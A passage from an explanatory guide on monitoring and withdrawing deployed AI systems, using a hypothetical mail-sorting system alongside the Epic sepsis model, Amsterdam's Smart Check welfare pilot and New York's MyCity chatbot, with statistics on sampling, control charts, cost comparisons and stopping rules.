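| Long complaints | 890 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| All other mail | 8,500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

To estimate the misses in a group, she multiplies the number of requests she found by the size of the group and divides by the number of messages she read from it. The estimates add up to about 17, close to the true figure of 20. If she ignored the groups and applied the overall rate of 3 requests in 300 messages, or 1 percent, to all unflagged mail, she would estimate 98.

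If there are eight missed requests among the scanned letters, this sample has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one. But she has read only 100 messages from the largest group, and by the rule of three that group could still contain up to 255 misses. Weighted sampling is good for finding faults and learning what they look like, but its estimate of the total number of faults can be less certain than one from a random sample of the same size.

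Besides risky mail, the officer may give extra attention to mail from groups whose members would suffer most from a missed request or who are unlikely to complain, such as people who write in a second language. A normal month provides too few cases to measure the system's performance precisely for small groups. If the system finds 12 of 20 scanned requests, the 95 percent interval for the share it finds in that group runs from 39 to 78 percent. The company can narrow the interval by seeding another 100 scanned letters and reporting the result separately.

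If the system gives each message a score, the officer can also read the messages that scored just below the threshold for a flag. This is an efficient way to find borderline misses, but it will not find a request that the system classified as a newsletter and scored far below the threshold.

### Why performance changes after launch

A test shows how the system performed on that day's mail. Performance can change over time because the inputs, the surroundings or the system itself have changed, which is called drift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes in hospitals into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A routine update of the patient records software can alter the definition of a variable the model relies on. A merger with rural practices brings in different patients. When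 a celebrity falls ill, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests.

The mail company can expect similar changes:

| What changes | Example | Who may notice |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's system | The hosting company replaces the model, and the new one overlooks very short requests | Nobody, without a test |
| The company's technology | The post room buys a scanner that saves letters at a lower resolution | Post room, IT |
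| The senders | The company takes over a Polish retailer and receives mail in Polish | Customer service |
| People's behaviour | A consumer group publishes a template letter, and hundreds of people use it | Data protection team |
| The definition | A court rules that a question about the source of an address counts as a request | Data protection officer |

The supplier's updates are the hardest to notice because nothing in the company has changed. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features. The company can ask for notice in the contract and run its seeded cases after every announced update.

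Finlayson and colleagues assign tasks to both a system's users and the committee that governs it. Users report when the system's output stops matching their own judgement, or when their work has changed in ways the IT department may not know about. The committee watches the figures, makes reporting easy, and tells people what happened to the concerns they reported. It also keeps track of changes elsewhere that could affect the system. At the mail company, a shared calendar would be enough, with the post room recording the new scanner and marketing recording the next campaign.

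### A control chart for precision

Monthly figures go up and down even when nothing has changed. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, helps separate ordinary variation from a real change. It has a line for the long-term average and limits on either side, usually three standard errors away. A standard error is the typical amount a figure varies by chance.

Over its first months, the mail system flags about 230 messages a month with an average precision of 78 percent. The standard error is

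√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 230) ≈ 0.027

Three standard errors are about 8 percentage points, so the limits are roughly 70 and 86 percent. A month at 74 percent is within the limits and needs no explanation, but a month at 68 percent does, because a stable system would fall below the lower limit by chance only about once in 700 months. The limits are wider when fewer messages are flagged, so the company has to recalculate them if that number changes much.

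The chart is slow to show small changes. If true precision dropped to 72 percent, only about one month in four would fall below the limit. Many users of control charts therefore also investigate long runs on one side of the average, such as eight months in a row. By chance alone, all eight months would be below the average only once in 256 sets of eight.

A point outside the limits does not prove that the system has become worse. Suppose customers send only 100 requests in a quiet month. The system finds 90 of them and raises the usual 50 or so false alarms, so precision drops to 64 percent although recall and the false alarm rate are unchanged. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable fall in a system that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to die or enter hospital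 within 90 days. The researchers scored more than five million veterans a year and counted the highest-scoring tenth as high-risk. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, precision fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms, while the share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. The researchers found no notable change in accuracy, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra false alarms.

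Precision also doesn't measure misses. After an unannounced update, the mail system might find 140 of the 200 requests instead of 180 and raise 39 false alarms instead of 50. Precision would still be 78 percent, its average, but missed requests would have tripled from 20 to 60. An update that made the system flag only the most obvious requests would even raise precision.

A second chart, showing the number of flagged messages, would probably reveal this change, because the system flagged 179 messages and chance alone would rarely take the number below about 185. But a drop in requests would have the same effect on that chart. A chart of recall on seeded cases is clearer. With 100 seeded cases a month and an average recall of 90 percent, the chart's lower limit is 81 percent, and a system whose recall had fallen to 70 percent would almost certainly score below that.

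Even a recall chart shows only whether performance is stable. A system that finds 90 percent of requests every month will look stable on the chart but miss the 95 percent criterion every time. An average can also hide a change in one group. If the system went from finding 12 of 20 scanned requests to only 4, total recall would fall from 90 to 86 percent, which is well within the limits. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups for this reason.

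### Override rates, complaints and logs

Some figures that companies already collect can point to a problem without a special test. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* suggests several, including the number of alerts, how often users override the system, how long they take to respond, and safety events. All of these can also have harmless explanations.

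The override rate at the mail company is the share of flagged messages that the clerks reject, normally 50 of 230, or 22 percent. If it falls to 8 percent, the system may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading carefully. The time they spend on each message helps to tell these apart. If it has dropped from a minute to ten seconds, somebody should check a few of the messages they accepted. A rise is ambiguous too, since a new clerk may be rejecting genuine requests. The rate also does not cover the 9,770 unflagged messages, because the clerks do not see them.

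Complaints reveal few of the missed requests, and usually only after the deadline has passed. If one in ten affected senders complains, the company hears about two of the 20 misses a month. When the average is two a month, chance alone will produce four or more complaints in about one month in seven, so a doubling is weak evidence of a new fault. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that the system is working, particularly when the people affected do not know their rights. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses a similar problem in British hospitals, where AI could clear X-rays without a radiologist reading them. It argues that incident reports are insufficient because people rarely file them for medical devices, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images the AI called normal.

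A single complaint can still be a useful clue. If a customer's ignored request was in a photograph of a handwritten note, the officer can search for other photographs from that month.

Logs record what the system did with each message, but not what it should have done. They can show that the model's version number changed on Tuesday, that the number of unreadable attachments doubled, or that the system now gives most messages lower scores. Where the right answers arrive late, TRIAGE recommends using such indirect indicators and regularly retesting the system on new cases. The indicators can change without performance getting worse, as may happen when the mix of mail changes greatly before Christmas. The system can also miss more requests while every figure in the log looks normal. Detailed logs may also contain the private letters the company is supposed to protect. Workshop participants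 asked Rao and colleagues how they could review logs without invading users' privacy.

When a system predicts events, people's reactions to its predictions can distort its performance figures. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines what happens when clinicians act on a warning and prevent the predicted harm. The patient stays well, so the correct warning is counted as a false alarm. Mail sorting does not have this problem, because a request remains a request whatever the clerk does with it. The problem would arise if the company used a system to predict which requests the team would answer late, because the team would hurry to answer those first.

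### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Many of these difficulties arose with a system that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US supplier of patient records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The system calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked a sepsis model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 percent. At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases (its recall), and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its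 precision). These counts imply an accuracy of about 80 percent, while a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93 percent. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts gave doctors little new information.

Epic, the developer, had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore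 learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered its definition of little clinical use.

The university switched the alerts off in April 2020, before this study appeared. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, explain that the model was raising spurious alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the patients and, with them, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital acted after nurses complained of too many alerts, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

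Wong, Cao and colleagues then counted the alerts the model would have produced in 24 hospitals. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the additional ones may have been, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The nurses' reports were still a good reason to act, because staff who receive too many alerts stop responding to them.

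In the eight weeks before the pandemic reached these hospitals, the share of patients with alerts stayed between 9 and 10 percent. A control chart of alerts would have looked reassuring, even though the Michigan records from the previous year show that the model missed two-thirds of the cases it was meant to detect. The nurses noticed the excess alerts within weeks, but it took a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays to find the missed cases.

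Epic released a better version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had first adjusted it to their own data. The new version outperformed the original at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. According to Epic, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

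Results also varied between sites. To find 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital could not copy another's threshold and expect the same recall. At this recall, precision was between 13 and 26 percent, and the negative predictive value was 97 to 99 percent even though the model missed four in ten cases. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower recall there from 60 to about 42 percent.

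The unit of counting can change a result just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays with the same new model. When they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the area under the curve was 0.86 and precision was 14.5 percent. When they counted every prediction separately, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4 percent. A nurse who receives every alert gets something closer to the second result. The mail company faces a smaller version of this choice when a customer writes three times about the same deletion and the system flags only the last message, finding the request perhaps two weeks late.

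### Monitoring in practice

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) presents a national survey of US hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI in 2024, 79 percent said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58 percent said they did so for all or most of them. Another 18 percent said they did not know. About half of the invited hospitals took part, and the chief information officer typically answered for the hospital.

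The survey does not show what the monitoring consisted of, and interviews suggest that it is often modest. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, mostly in the United States. Nearly all of them knew that models deteriorate, but the researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. One medical informatics chief recalled that his institution had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then started checking once a year. A hospital with a yearly check could truthfully count itself among the 79 percent, so a high survey figure can coexist with weak monitoring. The researchers found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common each practice is.

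Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described similar gaps outside medicine. They said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that, in radiology, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports, which may not reveal a new problem quickly.

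Most of the failures the experts described to Owens and colleagues were discovered by chance or through improvised checks. One expert had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher said that the data made no sense. Some experts wanted to borrow methods from laboratory medicine, where staff routinely test their instruments with samples of known value, much as the mail company does with its seeded requests.

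## When should a system be checked, adjusted or withdrawn?

The seeded cases show that the mail system finds about 90 percent of the requests, while the company requires 95. It can respond in four ways:

- Keep running: the system continues unchanged, with the usual monitoring.
- Check more closely: the system continues while the company gathers more evidence, for example from a larger sample of unflagged mail, and decides again on a set date.
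- Adjust: the company or the provider changes something, such as the threshold, the staff's instructions or the kinds of mail the system handles.
- Withdraw: the company stops using the system for good and does the work another way.

Suspending a system gives the company time to make any of these decisions. The system may return unchanged because the alarm was false, return after an adjustment, or be withdrawn. The company can also suspend only part of its use, for example by having a person read all scanned letters while the system sorts the rest. Suspensions and closer checks both need an end date, because without one the company could end up withdrawing a system without ever deciding to, or using closer checks as a reason to keep running a doubtful one.

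### The order of questions

The company can reach a decision by asking five questions in this order:

1. Is serious harm continuing?
2. Is the measurement sound?
3. Does the fault lie in the inputs, the settings, the way staff use the system, the model or the requirement?
4. Can the company test a remedy before more people come to harm?
5. Is the fallback process better?

Limiting harm comes first because the other questions can take weeks to answer. Suppose a woman complains that the company ignored her request to delete her new address, and that her violent former husband has since found it. The data protection officer doesn't yet know whether this was a single error or one of many, but she can have staff start reading all unflagged mail about addresses that afternoon. If the alarm is false, staff will have done some extra reading. EU law can require an organisation to suspend a high-risk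 system.

Next, the officer checks whether the test was run correctly. Somebody may have sent the seeded requests to the wrong mailbox, or the spam filter may have removed some of them. Finding a flaw in the test does not show that the system works, so the company should repeat the test by a fixed date.

If the result holds, the pattern of errors often indicates where the fault lies:

| Location of the fault | Sign at the mail company | Possible remedy |
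|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Most missed requests came through the new scanner | Scan at a higher resolution |
| Settings | Most missed requests scored just below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Use by staff | The system flagged the requests, but clerks dismissed them | Change the instructions or the workload |
| Model | Misses of all kinds rose overnight | Ask the provider to restore the old version |
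| Requirement | Experts disagree on whether the missed messages are requests | Define a request more clearly and test again |

A system may have more than one fault. The sepsis model at Michigan had problems caused by its developer's definition of sepsis and, later, by a change in the patients.

The company can test many remedies without exposing anyone to them. It can run the adjusted system on last month's mail, or on incoming mail in a shadow run, in which the existing process continues and nobody acts on the adjusted system's output. If a remedy can only be tested on real people, the trial should be small, and somebody should be able to correct mistakes quickly.

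Finally, the company compares the system with the fallback, which here is clerks reading all mail by hand. Clerks miss requests too, so the company should send them seeded cases as well. If the system fails its criterion but is still better than the fallback, the company might keep it for a few months with extra safeguards while it looks for something better.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a missed request costs the company 2,000 euros on average, including legal advice and compensation. Suppose also that a flagged message costs 10 euros, because a clerk reads it, looks up the sender and records the result, and that just reading a message by hand costs 1.50 euros. Tests suggest that clerks reading every message would miss 6 of the 200 monthly requests. With a lower threshold, the system would miss 4 and flag 900 messages.

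| Option | Missed requests | Cost of misses | Cost of reading and handling | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system as it is | 20 | €40,000 | 230 × €10 = €2,300 | €42,300 |
| Return to hand reading | 6 | €12,000 | 10,000 × €1.50 = €15,000 | €27,000 |
| Lower the threshold | 4 | €8,000 | 900 × €10 = €9,000 | €17,000 |

Lowering the threshold costs the least and meets both main criteria, with a recall of 98 percent and fewer than 1,000 flagged messages. If recording each of the 194 requests that clerks found by hand also cost 10 euros, hand reading would cost 1,940 euros more, but the ranking of the options would stay the same.

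The 2,000 euros is the least certain figure. If *c* is the cost of a missed request, the monthly totals are:

- keep the system: 2,300 + 20*c*
- hand reading: 15,000 + 6*c*
- lower threshold: 9,000 + 4*c*

Keeping the system as it is and lowering the threshold cost the same when 16*c* = 6,700, or when a miss costs about 419 euros. Lowering the threshold is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than that. Hand reading is never the cheapest of the three options, because it costs more to run than the lower threshold and misses more requests. If the provider refused to change the threshold, however, hand reading would be cheaper than the current system once a miss cost more than about 907 euros. The head of legal therefore doesn't need to know whether a miss costs 1,500 or 2,500 euros, since the best option is the same for both.

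The number of misses under the lower threshold matters more. If it were above nine a month instead of four, hand reading would be cheaper. Suppose the company tests the new threshold with 100 seeded requests and the system finds 98. The 95 percent interval for recall would be about 93 to 99 percent, or between 1 and 14 misses a month, so the test wouldn't show which option is cheaper. If the system found 392 of 400, the interval would be about 96 to 99 percent, or 2 to 8 misses, and the lower threshold would be cheaper even with 8 misses. The estimate of six misses for hand reading needs the same kind of check.

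The table leaves out what the company originally paid for the system because this is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover whichever option it chooses. Future costs belong in the comparison. If the company could cancel a licence fee of 5,000 euros a month, both options that use the system would cost 5,000 euros more, and the lower threshold would still be cheapest at 22,000 euros.

### Harms without a price

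A company that values each harm at an average of 2,000 euros gives the same weight to a customer who receives an unwanted newsletter for another month and a woman whose former husband finds her address. Once every harm has a price, the company can justify any harm with a large enough saving, although the people harmed do not share in that saving.

The company should therefore set hard limits that every option must meet before costs are compared. It might require that a person reads every message mentioning a threat or violence within a day, and that recall for scanned letters is at least 90 percent. The current system finds only 12 of 20 scanned requests, or 60 percent, so it fails regardless of cost. The option of lowering the threshold must meet the same limits.

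A hard limit must also be achievable. A rule against ever missing a request would exclude all three options, including reading requests by hand, and managers would soon ignore it.

Some people would exclude whole uses of AI. Amnesty International, for example, wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and asks them to stop using such systems before a ban arrives (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The Netherlands has particular reason to consider this, because its tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in applications for childcare benefits (*AI Debris*, 2026). *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years.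 Some of them fell into poverty. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such systems, would instead allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strictly defined conditions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an AI system to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), a summary of Trouw's report, adds that the city hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

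The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model whose predictions people can trace to individual factors. It scored each application on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid factors that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

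Amsterdam also had to define fairness. It chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, this share was 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent for Dutch ones. But among the people the model flagged, 33 percent of the non-Dutch and 40 percent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The model therefore looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first measure and to Dutch applicants on the second.

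The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop. It argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other factors from the model and continued.

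The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, who made more errors against women and Dutch nationals. The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the model's bias.

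To correct it, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened this gap.

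In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's own description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding those who needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

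Accounts of the results differ. openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false alarms than under the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. One difficulty is that the city may have had nothing to compare the model with. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced manual screening. The city's description supports Lighthouse, because it describes staff checking the applications the model flagged, rather than independently screening all of them.

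A pilot of this size could also easily be too small to show whether the model is biased. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher for women. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

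### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

The main argument for stopping is that the city had made preventing discrimination a condition and could not show that it had met that condition. Under such a condition, an inconclusive result counts against the system. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, added in early November that the city had not sufficiently shown that Smart Check was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. A live pilot also imposed that risk on people who depended on the money.

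The main argument against stopping is that the fallback was biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the choice "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but postponed it several times. Some of the model's faults also looked fixable. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low and raising it could easily have reduced the number of people flagged, although a low threshold would not have explained the reversed bias.

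The case for ending live use seems stronger, because the model had met neither of its aims and its correction had failed on new applicants. It is less clear that the city should have abandoned the research. It could have continued with a shadow run, as it had before the pilot, and learned more without the model sending anyone to an investigator. De Zwart would probably still have objected, since he considered the project a bad idea even if the city followed every recommended safeguard. Ending the pilot also left the bias among caseworkers unchanged, and the decision would have been easier to defend if the city had set a deadline for dealing with it.

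### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running for almost two years after journalists documented its errors. The city released it in autumn 2023 to explain rules to business owners. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that its answers would lead businesses to break the law, for example by taking a cut of workers' tips or refusing cash in shops.

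The city knew about the danger. The Markup (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information. He said government could not lose that kind of trust "even one time". But the contractor recalled that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?", and there is no sign that anyone had decided what would be grounds for saying no.

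Mayor Eric Adams promised repairs, and THE CITY (2024) found that the city had changed the warning on the page, describing the chatbot as a beta product, meaning a trial version, and telling users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice. This left shop owners to find the errors, though they had used the chatbot because they did not know the rules. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

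In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general government services. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked the chatbot the same question about business waste twice, it first said that it had no information and then gave a detailed answer. The responsible office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

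The office claimed an accuracy of over 95 percent. According to the New York City Comptroller, it had divided by the number of recorded prompts with answers. Dividing by the number of questions people asked would have given weekly rates of 84.8 to 92.7 percent for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71 percent negative feedback, while the office divided the negative ratings by all prompts and got about 2 percent. Neither number measures the share of bad answers, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who leave none may not know that an answer was wrong. A sample of questions graded by people who know the rules would have been better evidence.

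The auditors recommended a review of the whole MyCity project to decide whether to continue, change or end it. The office disagreed with the recommendation but said it would welcome a review. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who faced a budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was directing visitors to its main website.

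### Why organisations keep faulty systems

New York reportedly spent nearly 600,000 dollars on the chatbot's foundations, and Amsterdam had spent a similar amount on its own system. Spending that much may make officials hesitate to admit that a system does not work, yet Amsterdam stopped within months of its pilot. Its team had a condition that could end the project, and an elected official had to defend the result before the council. New York had a promise that the chatbot would improve, but no deadline. The comparison is limited because a wrongful fraud investigation is more alarming than bad advice from a chatbot, and because Dutch officials remembered the childcare scandal.

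New York also had a fallback, because official websites already listed the correct rules. Many organisations have no such fallback. *AI Debris* describes how workflows and performance expectations adapt to an AI system until it is hard to return to the old method, and how people's judgement weakens when they rely on the system. At the mail company, reading all mail by hand takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. If the company has cut that job, it can't suspend the system without letting mail pile up. It should name the people who would do the reading and have them practise, for example by reading one full day's mail every quarter.

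The company can avoid New York's open-ended trial by writing stopping rules before launch. A stopping rule fixes which result leads to which action, and by when. The mail company might adopt these:

- If the system finds fewer than 81 of the month's 100 seeded requests, the data protection officer has a larger sample read within a week.
- If it fails the 95 percent criterion in a quarterly test, the company has eight weeks to adjust it and pass a new test. Otherwise it withdraws the system.
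- If it breaks a hard limit, the company suspends it for the affected mail on the same day.
- Any trial ends on a fixed date unless the head of legal extends it in writing.

The rule about trials requires whoever wants to continue one to justify doing so. A strict rule can stop a good system through bad luck, but carefully chosen limits make this unlikely. A system that truly finds 90 percent of requests would find fewer than 81 in a monthly check of 100 only about once in 500 months. Managers may sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule, which they should write down before the next result arrives.

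### The decision record

A decision record allows somebody who was not in the room to understand the choice and challenge it later. For the mail system, it could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version in use on 3 March; sorting of incoming mail |
| Evidence | 90 of 100 seeded requests found (interval 83 to 94 percent); 12 of 20 scanned requests found |
| Probable cause | Threshold too high; poor reading of scans |
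| Options | Keep, hand reading, lower threshold, with costs and assumptions |
| Hard limits | Failed for scanned letters |
| Decision | Suspend for scans; test a lower threshold for other mail |
| Dissent | Customer service fears delays and wants two more clerks |
| People already affected | Search the last three months of unflagged mail for missed requests |
| Tasks | Names and deadlines for the provider, IT and the data protection team |
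| Next decision | 14 April, or earlier if a hard limit is broken |
| Signature | The person who made the decision |

The rejected options belong in the record because a regulator may ask why the company did not return to reading requests by hand. The entry on people already affected is easy to forget, but it is needed because a new threshold will not move a request that has been in the wrong queue since January.

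An organisation should keep its record of a system accurate after withdrawing the system. Amsterdam's public description of Smart Check has the status "Out of use" but still lists better selection and more equal treatment among the system's advantages. It omits the pilot's results and the city's reasons for stopping. Another city that read only this page might decide to build the same kind of system.

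Old outputs can also do harm. *AI Debris* warns that they can remain in an organisation's records and influence later decisions. If the mail company used its old "no request" labels to train a replacement, the new system would learn to miss the same requests. The company should mark these labels as unreliable or delete them.

### Before a suspended system restarts

Whoever wants to restart the system should have to show that it is ready. At the mail company, this means showing that:

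- the team has found the cause, or at least that the remedy works on the kinds of mail that failed
- the system passes on new cases that nobody used to develop the remedy
- results have not become worse for other groups of senders
- staff have dealt with the requests missed before the suspension
- monitoring would detect the same fault if it returned
- the fallback process is ready in case the company has to stop again

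The system must find at least 389 of 400 new seeded requests if the company wants the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to reach 95 percent. Scanned letters need a separate test. Someone other than the person who made the repair should confirm the results.

A corrected system may pass its test and still fail in use, as Smart Check did on live applications. The mail company should therefore restart its system in stages. For the first month, clerks could continue to read all mail by hand without seeing the system's flags, and the officer could compare their results with the system's each week. The following month, they could read only the scanned letters and a random sample of the rest. Reading all the mail by hand costs up to 15,000 euros in the first month, but any request the system misses then still has a good chance of reaching the data protection team in time.

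## How well do people catch AI errors, and does training help?

The mail company relies on people to catch the system's mistakes. Clerks reject false alarms, customer service passes on requests that the system missed, and the data protection officer reads samples of unflagged mail. Reviewers can over-rely on the system by accepting a wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance by behaviour rather than feelings, so a clerk who says she distrusts the system but approves every flag still over-relies on it.

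### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well an applicant would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems used only age, education, income and an interview score.

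In summer 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair system and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

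Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, but those with an AI system earned no more than those without one.

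The grades still affected the outcome. Participants who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports that interpretation. But it also means that reviewers can pass on some of a system's bias even when they mostly ignore its advice. The experiment was a game played for a few euros, in which adding up numbers was a poor substitute for a job. The generic systems were also more accurate on the researchers' data, so following them made sense for someone paid by results.

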